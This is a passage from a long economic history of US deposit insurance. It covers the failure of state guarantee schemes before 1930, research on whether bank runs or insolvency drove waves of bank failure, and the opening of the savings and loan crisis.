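Both mutual schemes were small and fairly selective about members, so unlimited liability may not fully explain their success. Indiana's free banks, which were outside the guarantee, did much worse, but almost anybody could open one. The surviving schemes closed in the 1860s, when Congress heavily taxed state banknotes.

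### Eight states try again

In the Panic of 1907, banks across the country limited withdrawals, which revived interest in guarantees. Oklahoma passed a deposit insurance law that year, and seven more states followed within a decade.

| State | First law | In operation from | Could a state bank stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 1907 | 1908 | No |
| Kansas | 1909 | 1909 | Yes |
| Texas | 1909 | 1909 | Only by posting a bond to cover its deposits |
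| Nebraska | 1909 | 1911 | No |
| South Dakota | 1909 | 1916 | No |
| Mississippi | 1914 | 1914 | No |
| North Dakota | 1917 | 1918 | No |
| Washington | 1917 | 1917 | Yes |

National banks could not join any of them, because the Comptroller ruled in 1908 that federal law did not allow it.

Small rural banks were the main supporters of state deposit guarantee laws. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) explains that these banks depended on one or two local crops and had the most to gain from sharing their losses. Large state banks and national banks in the cities fought the laws because they did not want to pay for other banks' bad farm loans. Eugene White found that the states adopting insurance had unit banking and low capital requirements, and therefore many small banks. Colorado, Minnesota and Missouri narrowly rejected similar laws. Kansas bankers near the Oklahoma border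 wanted insurance partly because their Oklahoma competitors already had it.

Earlier bank failures had little to do with which states adopted deposit insurance. White found no link between the two. Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance Altered the Composition of Bank Suspensions during the 1920s*, attribute this to failure rates before 1920 being low and similar in states with and without insurance. If the insured states had started with weaker banks, comparing them with other states would reveal little about the effect of insurance. Mississippi and Washington do seem to have adopted it hastily after local failures. In the other six insured states, the failure rate for 1903–08 averaged about 2.2 percent, against 2.1 percent in their uninsured neighbours, according to figures that Calomiris and Jaremski collected.

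Member banks paid for the insurance through a small annual premium, with extra premiums in an emergency up to a fixed maximum. No state promised to make up a shortfall. In Kansas the ordinary premium was 0.05 percent of the difference between a bank's insured deposits and its capital, and the maximum was 0.25 percent. In Wheelock and Wilson's example, a bank with $100,000 of insured deposits paid $45 a year if it had $10,000 of capital and $42.50 if it had $15,000, so an owner who put in another $5,000 saved $2.50 a year.

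Kansas tried to control risk with rules instead. A bank normally had to operate for a year and pass an examination before it could join, its capital had to equal at least 10 percent of its deposits, and it could pay depositors no more than 3 percent interest. The state dropped the capital requirement in 1917, during a farm boom. Clark Warburton, who later wrote a history of the scheme for the FDIC, thought enforcing the requirement could have prevented much of the rapid growth that ended in losses.

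The interest limit caused trouble from the start. Davison and Ramirez describe a state banker who complained to the governor that he had lost $16,000 of a good client's deposits to a national bank across the street that paid 4 percent. The state's insurance superintendent refused to license the national bankers' private insurer, largely because it would not impose the same limit on its members. The Kansas Supreme Court eventually ordered him to grant the license. Meanwhile, a director of that insurer joined a lawsuit challenging the state scheme as unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 1911. That year Kansas gave its banking commissioner the power to adjust the limit.

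### How the funds ran out

Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 as the First World War cut world supply. Farmers borrowed to buy and improve land. Then an index of wholesale commodity prices fell from 167 in June 1920 to 91 in January 1922, and many of these farmers could not repay. More than 5,000 American banks closed between 1921 and 1929. Most were small and rural, and many were in states that had never insured deposits.

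In Kansas 220 banks failed during the decade, and the insurance fund was far too small to meet its obligations. Its members held $168 million of deposits in 1923, so it could collect only about $420,000 a year at the maximum rate. That June its largest member, the American State Bank of Wichita, failed. The other insured banks took on $1.4 million of the loss in a reorganization, which was more than the fund could collect in three years at the maximum rate.

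Depositors of a failed member bank received certificates that paid interest, and the fund owed them the shortfall only after a receiver had sold all the bank's assets. Until then, nobody could tell how much the guarantee was worth. Wheelock and Wilson report that insured depositors in Kansas recovered, on average, 53 percent of their money from the failed banks' assets and 18 percent from the insurance scheme, and lost the other 29 percent. The depositors of 88 failed members got nothing from the fund.

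Supervision didn't make up for the lack of money. For a time the state allowed weak and even insolvent banks to stay open, and there is no record that any of them recovered.

Sound banks began to leave the guarantee system. Each member had deposited cash or bonds worth 0.5 percent of its insured deposits as security for its premiums, and in 1926 the state's supreme court ruled that a bank could withdraw by forfeiting them. A bank with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital could therefore leave for $500, while staying might cost it $225 a year to cover other banks' losses. By 1927, fewer than 10 percent of eligible banks still belonged.

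Banks in the compulsory states could also leave, by switching to a national charter. Calomiris and Jaremski found that once the collapse began, the share of remaining state banks that switched was roughly eight times as high as in neighbouring states. The banks that switched were also unusually large, so the funds lost some of their best sources of premiums.

All eight schemes had broken down by 1930. Depositors lost money in every state but Texas, although Mississippi eventually issued bonds to pay off its fund's deficit. Each member bank shared its scheme with hundreds of other banks, its premiums were capped, and it had no power to close a reckless member, so a sound bank had more to gain by leaving than by trying to police the others.

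### Taking deposits from the bank across the street

The collapse of crop prices would have ruined many of these banks with or without insurance. To find out what insurance added, Calomiris and Jaremski collected the accounts of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks for every second year from 1900 to 1920. The banks were in eight states in the region, of which Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had insurance.

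Calomiris and Jaremski used a method called a triple difference. They compared the change in deposits at insured banks after the law took effect with the change at national banks in the same state, which could not join the insurance system. This accounted for growth that might have come from the whole state prospering. State banks might also have been outgrowing national banks everywhere because they operated under looser rules. To account for this, Calomiris and Jaremski subtracted the corresponding gap between uninsured state banks and national banks in neighbouring states.

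Deposits rose 15.6 percent at insured banks and fell 13.8 percent at national banks in the same states, a gap of 29.4 percentage points. State banks without insurance did 1.4 points worse than national banks. The estimated effect of insurance is the sum of these two gaps, 30.8 points.

| | Insured state banks | National banks in the same states | State banks compared with national banks, without insurance | Effect of insurance |
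|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +15.6% | −13.8% | −1.4% | +30.8% |
| Loans | +25.2% | −6.5% | +6.8% | +24.9% |
| Cash, percentage points of assets | −2.5 | +4.2 | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Capital, percentage points of assets | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.5 | −2.6 |

These figures account for trends common to all the banks and for local differences in population, crops and competition. The percentages for deposits and loans are approximations from a model that uses logarithms. The exact effects would be about 36 percent for deposits and 28 percent for loans.

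Most of the insured banks' extra deposits came from national banks. The average insured bank gained $10,559, while the average national bank lost $23,248. There were about three state banks for every national bank, so the national banks' total losses equaled nearly three-quarters of the insured banks' total gains.

The effect on capital is harder to interpret. Relative to the general trend, the insured banks' capital ratio rose slightly, but those of other banks rose more. Deposit growth may explain part of the difference. If a bank has $15 of capital and $85 of deposits, and its deposits grow by 30.8 percent while its capital stays the same, capital falls from 15 percent of assets to about 12 percent. That would account for the whole effect without owners withdrawing any money. The bank is still riskier, but the lower ratio is weaker evidence of deliberate risk-taking than it first appears.

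Calomiris and Jaremski used delays in Nebraska and South Dakota to test whether insurance had caused the shift in deposits. Both states passed laws in 1909 that never took effect, and had to pass new ones before their schemes could begin, Nebraska's in 1911 and South Dakota's in 1916. If the conditions that made insurance popular had also made state banks grow, that growth should have appeared after the 1909 laws, before the schemes began. Yet state banks in the two states made no unusual gains on national banks until the schemes were running. This supports their account, though the evidence comes from two states, and South Dakota's scheme started just as the wartime boom was beginning to build.

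Deposit insurance did not clearly lead to more banks. Based on totals for six insured states and their neighbours, the estimated increase in the number of state banks was about 11 percent, with a standard error of 17 points. This is consistent with a large increase, a modest fall or no change.

### Why the boom mattered

Deposits in the first four states to adopt deposit insurance grew by 42 percent from 1908 to 1914, hardly more than the 39 percent in neighbouring states without it. From 1914 to 1919 they grew by 139 percent, compared with 90 percent in the neighbouring states.

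Within the insured states, banks grew fastest and took the most risk in counties whose crops had risen most in price. When Calomiris and Jaremski left out the war years, the effect of insurance on deposits fell from 30.8 to 20.4 percent, and its effect on cash fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4. The effect on capital changed little, from 2.6 points to 2.2. So insured banks already had relatively thin capital before the war, and the wartime boom then gave them risky ways to use the money. A study that ended in 1914 would have made the cost of the guarantee look fairly low.

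Depositors' behaviour changed as well. Uninsured state banks attracted fewer deposits over the next two years if they had lent out more of their assets or held more foreclosed property, and more deposits if they had more capital. At insured banks these links nearly disappeared, mainly from 1914 onward, although capital still mattered a little. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski 2019) concludes that depositors gave relatively little weight to the soundness of insured banks. The 2016 draft made the stronger claim that they seemed to ignore it.

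Calomiris and Jaremski also estimated the effects state by state, using the nearest available comparison group for each.

| Effect of insurance | Kansas (voluntary) | Nebraska (compulsory) | South Dakota (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +12.0% | +21.4% | +35.3% |
| Loans | +9.4% | +15.7% | +29.7% |
| Cash, points of assets | −0.3 (not significant) | −2.0 | −7.4 |
| Capital, points of assets | −1.5 | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.6 |

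They attribute the smaller effects in Kansas to its voluntary membership. Large, safe banks could stay out without giving up their state charters, so they contributed less to the subsidy for risky ones. That is plausible, but the Kansas comparison group also differs from the others, since it consists only of state banks that chose not to join. And the effects differ more between Nebraska and South Dakota, where membership was compulsory in both, than between Kansas and Nebraska.

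### Who joined and who failed in Kansas

Kansas is the most studied case because insured and uninsured state banks operated there side by side under otherwise similar rules. At the peak in 1923, 681 state banks belonged to the scheme and 357 did not.

From September 1920 to September 1926, 94 insured state banks and 28 uninsured ones failed. Wheelock and Wilson give failure rates of 4.6 percent for insured state banks, 2.3 percent for uninsured ones and 0.8 percent for national banks. These appear to be rates per two-year period, since 94 is about 14 percent of the banks insured in 1923. Wheelock's *Regulation and Bank Failures* found the highest failure rates in counties with the most farm distress and the most insured banks.

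Insured banks therefore failed about twice as often as uninsured state banks, but some of that difference existed before they had insurance. According to Calomiris and Jaremski, the banks that would later join had capital of 22.5 percent of assets in 1908, the year before the scheme began, compared with 25.1 percent for those that would stay out. By 1920 the figures were 13.0 and 17.0 percent. The wider gap suggests that moral hazard added to adverse selection. However, the widening is uncertain, because in a smaller sample that Wheelock and Wilson used, the gap narrowed from 5 points in 1910 to 1.5 in 1920.

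Wheelock and Wilson then tried to predict failures among 259 Kansas banks, 47 of which had failed by September 1928. Banks with less capital, fewer bonds and smaller reserves were more likely to fail. Once the model included these measures and the period, membership in the insurance scheme made no significant difference. Insurance may still have caused failures by leading banks to hold less capital and smaller reserves. But the same result would appear if banks that were already thinly capitalized had been more likely to join.

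A 1994 study by Wheelock and Kumbhakar provides better evidence of moral hazard. They found that insurance allowed members to operate with less capital than other banks until 1926, when the court ruling finally ended the scheme. If members had simply been risk-takers by nature, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to end with the guarantee.

The private insurer complicates the comparison with national banks. At the end of 1919 it covered 105 of the 267 national banks in Davison and Ramirez's sample, and those 105 held 47 percent of the group's assets. Davison and Ramirez argue that research treating Kansas national banks as uninsured may need revision. The correction is probably small, because the private scheme brought its members no extra deposits and lowered capital only at the smaller ones. Any bias in the triple difference would tend to make the effect of state insurance on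 capital look too small. The Kansas column in the table above excludes national banks.

### Researchers who found less harm

*Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures* (Felipe Aldunate, 2019) used a similar triple difference but reached a different conclusion about risk. It found that insured banks attracted more deposits and paid less for their funding, but that insurance had no overall effect on risk-taking or failure rates. Banks that had trouble raising money benefited the most, as supporters of the laws had hoped.

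Calomiris and Jaremski replied to an earlier draft, which compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began. They objected that the sample was small and that most of its insured years fell in the wartime boom, when the effects of insurance are hard to separate from those of high crop prices. Their own results suggest that the window was also too short. They estimate that insurance lowered the capital ratio by 1.2 points in the first two-year period and by 3.8 points in the third.

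Aldunate's published article covers all eight insured states and finds no overall increase in risk, while Calomiris and Jaremski's bank-level results come from three states. Both studies found that small banks reacted differently from large ones, so the overall result may depend partly on how many small banks are in each sample and how much weight they get. It is well established that deposits moved into insured banks. An increase in risk seems likely in the boom counties of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, and less certain elsewhere.

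To answer the question, Chung and Richardson looked at why each bank failed. In 1930 a Federal Reserve committee began filling in a form for every bank that had suspended business from 1921 to 1929. It sent the forms to regional and state officials, who consulted the banks' examiners and receivers where they could. Chung and Richardson sorted the recorded causes into those that insurance would be expected to reduce, mainly runs, and those it would be expected to increase, mainly mismanagement. When a form listed several causes, they gave the primary ones four times the weight of the secondary ones, though other weights led to the same results.

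In a typical year, states with deposit insurance had fewer bank suspensions from runs and more from mismanagement, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the next-to-last year of each insurance scheme, however, suspensions rose sharply and the scheme became unsustainable. These crises and local economic conditions explain nearly all of the difference in average suspension rates between insured and uninsured states.

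Chung and Richardson think this explains why people who studied the same schemes came to opposite conclusions, with reformers in the 1930s focusing on the runs that insurance had prevented and later economists focusing on the mismanagement. Calomiris and Jaremski cite the rise in mismanagement as support for their own view.

The causes listed on the forms call for some caution, because officials assigned them in hindsight and may have been quicker to blame the manager when the bank was insured and no run had taken place. The findings also depend on whether the crisis years are included. If bad loans piled up because insured depositors left their money in badly run banks, the final crisis was a delayed effect of the guarantee, and leaving it out makes insurance look harmless. If the crises came purely from falling crop prices, leaving them out is reasonable. Other researchers have found higher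 failure rates in insured states even after allowing for farm distress, which makes it hard to attribute the crises to prices alone.

### Why Congress adopted insurance anyway

Congress knew about this record when it debated federal insurance in 1933. The American Bankers Association published a study of the state schemes that year. Large banks and many economists opposed federal insurance, and President Franklin Roosevelt was reluctant to accept it.

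Thousands of banks had failed since 1930, and in March 1933 Roosevelt had to close every bank in the country for several days. Voters who had lost savings, or feared they would, now cared about deposit insurance, which had mostly been a cause of bankers at small banks. According to a 1994 history by Calomiris and White, Congress had passed none of the about 150 deposit insurance bills its members had introduced over the previous half-century.

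The Banking Act of 1933 was a bargain between Henry Steagall of Alabama, who chaired the House banking committee, and Senator Carter Glass of Virginia. Steagall wanted deposit insurance and wanted to preserve small unit banks. Glass disliked insurance but wanted to separate commercial banking from the securities business. The act established insurance and separated the two businesses. It eased the limits on branches only a little, although wider branching was the main alternative to insurance for making small-town banking safer.

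It was also reasonable to expect a national scheme to work better. The Kansas fund had insured hundreds of banks that depended on much the same harvest, whereas a national fund could use premiums from New York to cover losses in Kansas. The new fund also started with $150 million from the Treasury and more from the Federal Reserve Banks, so depositors had more reason to trust it.

Lawmakers seem to have understood the moral hazard too. Wheelock and Wilson, drawing on research by Mark Flood, describe the low coverage limit, the ceilings on deposit interest and the restrictions on new charters as attempts to contain it. Calomiris and Jaremski write in their 2017 policy brief, also called *Stealing Deposits*, that the original $2,500 limit was worth about $46,000 in 2016 money and that Congress had meant the insurance to be temporary.

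State banks outside the Federal Reserve could choose whether to join the federal deposit insurance system. In June 1934, 326 of the state banks in Kansas, more than 58 percent, were still uninsured.

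## Whether runs or losses cause waves of bank failure

The main argument for deposit insurance is that it prevents runs from destroying sound banks. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the banks that failed before 1934 were sound. If most were already insolvent, runs mainly determined when they closed, and insurance would have saved few of them while keeping many of the rest open longer.

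### How a run can ruin a sound bank

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic theory of bank runs in 1983. Depositors want to be able to withdraw at any time, but their bank has lent out most of the money and can't get it back early without taking a loss. On most days few people withdraw, and the bank pays them easily. But if depositors expect a rush, each does best to withdraw first, and the resulting rush forces the bank to sell assets cheaply and fail. The expectation of a rush and the expectation of calm can therefore both be self-fulfilling. Diamond and Dybvig wrote, as quoted in Blockworks' *It's a wonderful bank*, that the cause of a run "need not be anything fundamental about the bank's condition". In this theory, deposit insurance stops runs at no cost, because a sound bank never fails unless depositors run on it.

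In their 2026 review of the evidence, Correia and colleagues present a version in which loans can also go bad. A bank has cash C and loans L, and owes deposits D. Each dollar of loans will eventually pay back θ dollars. If withdrawals exceed the cash, a receiver takes over and collects less on the loans than the bank would have, by a fraction ρ. This gives two thresholds:

- The bank is insolvent, run or no run, if θ is below (D − C) / L.
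- A run can sink it if θ is below (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L).

In both cases the cash covers the first C of deposits and the loans have to cover the rest. If a bank has cash of 10, loans of 90 and deposits of 90, its loans have to cover 80 of the deposits, so the first threshold is 80/90, or 0.89. If receivership destroys a fifth of the loans' value, so that ρ is 0.2, the second threshold is 80/72, or 1.11.

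| Each dollar of loans pays back | If nobody runs | If everybody runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | The bank fails and depositors get 91 cents on the dollar | The bank fails and those at the back of the queue get 72 cents |
| $1.00 | Depositors get everything and the owners keep 10 | The bank fails and those at the back get 90 cents |
| $1.15 | Depositors get everything and the owners keep 23.5 | Even those at the back get everything, so nobody has a reason to run |

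The second row shows the case that worried Diamond and Dybvig. The loans are good and the owners still have their 10, but a depositor who expects a run should join it.

The number of banks in this position depends mostly on ρ and on capital. If receivership destroyed only 5 percent of the loans' value, the upper threshold would be 0.94 and the bank with good loans would be safe. It would also be safe with capital of 20 and deposits of 80, which would put the upper threshold at 0.97. If other banks would lend it 90 cents for every dollar its loans are worth, the upper threshold would drop to 0.99.

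In Diamond and Dybvig's theory, chance determines whether depositors run when the value of a bank's loans is between the two thresholds. In a later theory by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, each depositor has slightly different information about the loans, and everybody runs once the loans' value falls below a certain point between the thresholds. Panics hit only weak banks in this theory, although some of those banks would have survived without a run. Other economists assume that depositors can't tell good banks from bad, so bad news about the economy sets off runs on both.

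If runs struck at random, failures would be hard to predict from banks' accounts, and receivers would usually find decent loans. Failures caused by losses should instead come after years of worsening accounts, and receivers should recover little.

### What the accounts revealed in advance

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, tested whether runs or losses cause waves of bank failure, using the accounts of all national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. The data cover about 37,000 banks, of which 5,120 failed. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026.

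Most failing banks got into trouble slowly. In the modern data, bad loans rose by about 10 percentage points over a failing bank's last five years, and capital fell by 8 points as a share of assets in the years before failure. Failing banks also came to depend on expensive funding, such as short-term loans from other banks. Correia and colleagues used profits, reliance on expensive funding, recent growth, the bank's age and the state of the economy to predict which banks would fail.

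| | Before the FDIC | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranks a bank that fails within a year as riskier than one that doesn't | 86% of the time | 95% |
| The same, five years ahead | 74% | 83% |
| Failures caught, if the model wrongly flags 10% of survivors | 67% | 92% |
| Average fall in deposits just before failure | 13.7% | 2.6% |
| Failures in which deposits fell by more than 20% | 25% | 3% |

The first three rows cover 1863–1934 and 1959–2024, and the last two cover 1880–1934 and 1993–2024. Random guessing would rank the banks correctly half the time. The model did almost as well when Correia and colleagues restricted it to data available at the time of each prediction.

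Even so, most of the banks the model flagged survived. Before 1934, about 8 in 1,000 national banks failed in an average year. The model would have flagged 5 of them, along with about 100 banks that survived.

Failures with large withdrawals were as predictable as other failures, which is strong evidence against random runs as a common cause of failure. It is not evidence against the kind of panic Goldstein and Pauzner describe, since that also happens at weak banks.

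The results also suggest that uninsured depositors disciplined banks before the FDIC existed, but often late. Banks in the worst 5 percent on both profits and funding had a 27 percent chance of failing within three years. Their financial statements were public, and depositors in failed banks lost an average of 34 percent of their money. Alert depositors would have withdrawn early or demanded very high interest, but many left their money in, and hardly any banks seem to have paid such rates.

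### How many failures runs could explain

In the national bank receiverships reported by the Comptroller, receivers recovered an average of 52 percent of the book value of assets between 1863 and 1934, and more than 75 percent in only 8 percent of failures. Officials had expected low recoveries. When the average failed bank closed, they rated 36 percent of its assets good, 47 percent doubtful and 18 percent worthless. The assets rated worthless eventually brought in 8 cents on the dollar.

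A low recovery doesn't prove that a bank was insolvent before it closed, because closure can destroy value. Correia and colleagues allow for losses on the assets in receivership and the loss of the bank's charter value. Suppose a bank owed 90 for every 100 of assets and the receiver collected 70. If receivership had reduced the assets' value by 10 percent and the charter had been worth another 10 percent, the open bank was worth 70 / 0.9 × 1.1, or about 86. That is less than the 90 it owed, so it was insolvent before it closed. If the receiver had collected 75, the open bank would have been worth about 92 and would count as solvent.

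They then counted the solvent banks that had also lost more than 7.5 percent of their deposits just before closing. These are the failures that a run could plausibly have caused.

| Loss in receivership | Charter value | Insolvent with or without a run | Solvent, but suffered a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81% | Under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 68% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 22% |

The remaining banks count as solvent but had lost few deposits, so a run probably didn't cause them to fail. In the last row, failure destroys about a fifth of the bank's value. Runs on solvent banks would account for about 200 to 600 of the roughly 2,700 failures between 1880 and 1934 that have the necessary records.

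Correia and colleagues call the assumptions in the last row extreme. Under even more extreme assumptions, with receivership costing 20 percent of the assets' value and the charter worth 10 percent, only 40 percent of the failed banks would count as insolvent in any case. But receivers may not have done so badly. They needed the approval of a court and the Comptroller to sell assets, and the median receivership lasted six years, so they could often wait for better prices. A bank that had been losing money for years is also unlikely to have had a valuable charter. The true share is probably closer to the figures at the top of the table than to those at the bottom, though nobody can observe it directly.

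The Comptroller's records also suggest that runs caused few failures. His office blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of the more than 2,000 failures for which it gave a cause. But it gave no causes for failures in 1932 and 1933, when runs may have mattered most.

### Five waves compared

The next table applies the same measures to the largest waves of failure. Its first three rows cover only national banks and use averages for longer periods than their labels suggest. The 1893 row uses the average for the decades before 1914, the 1920s row for 1914–28, and the 1930–33 row for 1929 to the bank holiday of March 1933.

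| Wave | Main source of losses | Fall in deposits just before failure | Loss on failed banks' assets | More failures than the accounts predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Farm slump and business failures | 14% | 55% | Yes |
| 1920s | Farm loans and land | 16% | 52% | Little sign |
| 1930–33 | Collapse of incomes and asset prices | 21% | 50% | Yes, many |
| 1980s | Oil and gas loans, Latin American debt, recession | No data | 30% | Little sign |
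| 2008–12 | Property loans | 2% | 28% | Little sign |

The loss figure for the 1980s comes from Christopher James's study of 412 failures in 1985–88. The figure for 2008–12 is the FDIC's own average loss, so it isn't strictly comparable. Both are close to the losses in the three failures of 2026 described earlier.

For the last column, Correia and colleagues added up the predictions for individual banks and compared the totals with each year's failures. Since 1970, each extra predicted failure per 100 banks has been accompanied by about one extra actual failure, and the predictions explain 81 percent of the year-to-year variation. Before 1934, each extra predicted failure was accompanied by about 1.6 actual ones, and the predictions explain only 38 percent of the variation. Most of the excess over predicted failures comes from the Depression.

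In 1893 depositors ran on strong and weak banks alike. Many banks survived by suspending withdrawals, often by joint decision of the local clearinghouse, an association through which a city's banks settled payments. Clearinghouses also issued certificates, backed by all their members, that banks could use in place of cash. The 1920s had no comparable national panic, but small rural banks closed steadily after the farm boom ended.

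From 1929 to March 1933, national banks failed at about 3.7 percent a year, six times the rate of 1914–28. Runs clustered in late 1930, in the spring and summer of 1931, after Britain left the gold standard that September, in Chicago in June 1932, and in the months before the March 1933 bank holiday. By contrast, banks that went into receivership after the holiday hadn't lost deposits on average, and receivers recovered 65 percent of their assets, partly because the government had closed some fairly healthy banks.

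The two modern waves were slower. In the 2008 financial crisis, the worst runs hit investment banks, money market funds and other lenders outside the insured system. Failures of insured banks did not peak until 2010, after supervisors had time to find the losses.

### Why banks fail together

Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 banks fail each year, and more than 20 would fail in fewer than one year out of 500. Now suppose the chance is 0.2 percent in nine years out of ten and 8.2 percent in the tenth, when something hits all the banks at once. The average is still 1 percent, but about 2 banks fail in a normal year and 82 in a bad one.

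Bank failures look much more like the second case. Illinois's free banks had southern bonds in common, and rural Kansas banks all depended on the harvest. Even banks with branches in many states can all make the same bet on property prices.

A credit boom makes the shared bet bigger. While prices are rising, borrowers who get into trouble can sell their collateral at a profit, so few default and lending looks safe. Banks compete to lend more, so they lend to weaker borrowers against more expensive collateral. The loans made near the peak take a few years to go bad, and by then many banks hold a lot of them.

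*Failing Banks* finds that the assets of failing banks grew by 34 percent after inflation from ten years to three years before failure, and then shrank. Most of the growth was in loans, and in the modern data property lending grew fastest. Rapid growth predicted failure three to five years later, but the banks most likely to fail within a year were already shrinking. The same rise and fall appears at banks that failed outside major crises, so the pattern doesn't arise only because crises follow booms.

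Growth explains the failures before 1934 less well, perhaps because a bank with one office had limited room to grow. But Bank of United States in 1930, Franklin National in 1974, Continental Illinois in 1984 and Washington Mutual in 2008 had all expanded rapidly before they failed, and each was the largest bank failure in US history at the time.

### The Depression and the case for runs

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the best-known account of runs as a cause of bank failure in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). They argued that "self-justifying" runs in the Depression brought down many banks that were solvent but short of cash. Their main example was Bank of United States, a New York bank that failed in December 1930. Friedman later called it a "perfectly good bank", and he and Schwartz thought its failure did much to destroy confidence in other banks.

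Later research weakened that example by showing that the bank had lent heavily against property in a falling market, lent to its own insiders and used fraud to hide its condition. Examiners knew about the problems well before the run. Eugene White found that the banks that failed in 1930 had less capital and fewer liquid assets than the survivors. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied the Chicago panic of June 1932 and concluded that depositors ran on both solvent and insolvent banks, but only insolvent ones failed.

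Still, Friedman and Schwartz's argument is strongest for the Depression. Failing banks lost a larger share of their deposits before they closed than in any other wave, and more banks failed than one would have predicted from their accounts. Gary Richardson examined the causes that officials recorded for bank closures from 1929 to 1933. Losses were the leading cause, but a shortage of cash seems to have mattered more than in most other periods.

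Richardson and William Troost also found something close to an experiment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously to banks under pressure, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did not. On Atlanta's side of the border between their districts, fewer banks suspended business, especially in the 1930 panic, and the economy recovered sooner. A loan doesn't make a deeply insolvent bank solvent, so some of the banks that closed on the St. Louis side were probably solvent or close to it.

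The low estimates also call for caution because the receivership data include about 1,600 national bank failures from 1929 to 1934, fewer than a fifth of the roughly 9,000 banks that failed in the Depression. Most of the others were state banks, which tended to be smaller.

The other reason is that the test is applied to one bank at a time. If the panics of 1930 cut off credit, ruined businesses and pushed down prices, they helped cause the bad loans that receivers found in 1932. The test would count a bank with those loans as insolvent, even though runs on other banks had contributed to its losses. Friedman and Schwartz cared most about this part of their argument, and accounts of individual banks can't settle it.

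### Runs that banks survived

Studies of failed banks miss every run that a bank survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles for runs, including those that banks survived. It identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. In 2,074 of them, slightly more than half, the bank did not fail. The resulting database contained about 95 percent of the events at national banks that were known from other sources.

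A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. The increase was 59 points for the weakest tenth of banks and about 10 for the strongest tenth. Even 10 points is large, since less than 1 percent of all national banks failed in an average year. Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, therefore goes too far in describing the strongest banks as "essentially never" failing after a run. But some of these banks only looked strong, because published accounts don't reveal fraud or losses that a bank has not yet admitted.

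The closest thing to Diamond and Dybvig's random run is one that starts from a mistake. The researchers found 53 of these at national banks. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with a bank in Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, people saw a crowd that had come to watch a famous boxer make a deposit and thought it was a run. Such runs raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, and did not raise it for the strongest third of banks. That amounts to about six failures, too few for a precise estimate. One of the failed banks was in Clovis, New Mexico, where a false rumour started a run in 1924. Examiners then rated all the bank's assets doubtful, and depositors got back 29 cents on the dollar.

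Strong banks survived runs by paying out quickly and in public, sometimes having cash delivered in plain view, or by borrowing from other banks. About 28 percent of the national banks that survived a run suspended withdrawals and then reopened. Before 1914 about a third of runs on national banks ended in failure, compared with two-thirds between 1929 and March 1933. One possible reason is that the Federal Reserve had prevented many of the runs on healthy banks, so a larger share of the remaining runs were on weak ones. Another is that banks had come to rely on the Federal Reserve and had let their own arrangements for mutual aid weaken.

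Deposits and loans at banks that survived a run fell by about 7 percent of assets and stayed down for more than four years. The runs that began with a mistake are better evidence that runs themselves cause harm, because the local economy hadn't prompted them. After these runs, deposits fell by about 5 percent of assets and recovered within two years, but lending was still about 5 percent lower after three years.

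| After a run in a city | The bank failed | The bank survived |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits at the city's national banks | About 30% lower | About 10% lower |
| Loans by the city's national banks | About 40% lower | About 10% lower |
| Manufacturing | More than 5% lower | No significant change |

The manufacturing figures cover 30 large cities from 1917 to 1935, and the Depression dominates them. A local slump could also have caused both the run and the fall in output. Even so, a 10 percent fall in a city's lending is substantial, and a count of bank failures would leave out both that and the harm to people who couldn't get at their money during a suspension.

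### What insurance changed

Deposit insurance has reduced runs. Sudden withdrawals are now rare at failing banks, although large uninsured depositors can still pull their money out very quickly, as they did in March 2023. Insurance also spares small savers the losses and the years of waiting for their money that followed a failure before 1934.

Deposit insurance has done much less to prevent insolvency than to stop runs. Runs on solvent banks probably caused between 8 and 22 percent of the earlier failures, so a perfectly trusted insurer would have prevented at most about a fifth of them, leaving aside any effect of panics on the wider economy. A study of 46 countries by Matthew Baron, Verner and Wei Xiong found that banking crises without panics still led to severe falls in lending and output. Governments that stop a run still have to deal with the capital that banks have lost.

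Before deposit insurance, runs also closed insolvent banks, though often late. In the modern data, insured deposits flow into banks in the five years before they fail. A study that Correia and colleagues review found that when Denmark temporarily insured all deposits during the financial crisis, money also moved to weaker banks, which kept lending to risky and less productive firms.

The bank in the first row of the thresholds table owes 8 more than it has. Without insurance, a run would eventually close it. With insurance, it can stay open, and if it loses another 4 a year and its supervisor waits two years to act, it will be short by 16.

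Closing banks later has not clearly made the average failure more expensive. Losses on failed banks' assets were about 30 percent in the late 1980s, compared with 48 percent before the FDIC. Better accounting probably helps, as does the FDIC's practice of selling a failed bank quickly to a healthy one. But those figures leave out the thrifts, whose regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open for years.

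## How the savings and loan crisis grew

### Long loans and short deposits

In 1980 the FSLIC insured 3,993 thrifts with $604 billion of assets, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Most of those assets were long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. Thrifts funded these loans with savings deposits, which customers could move at short notice, and made money as long as they paid depositors less than their old mortgages earned. Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, point out that earlier rises in interest rates had never been large enough to exhaust the capital that thrifts had built up with the help of tax breaks and limits on new competitors.

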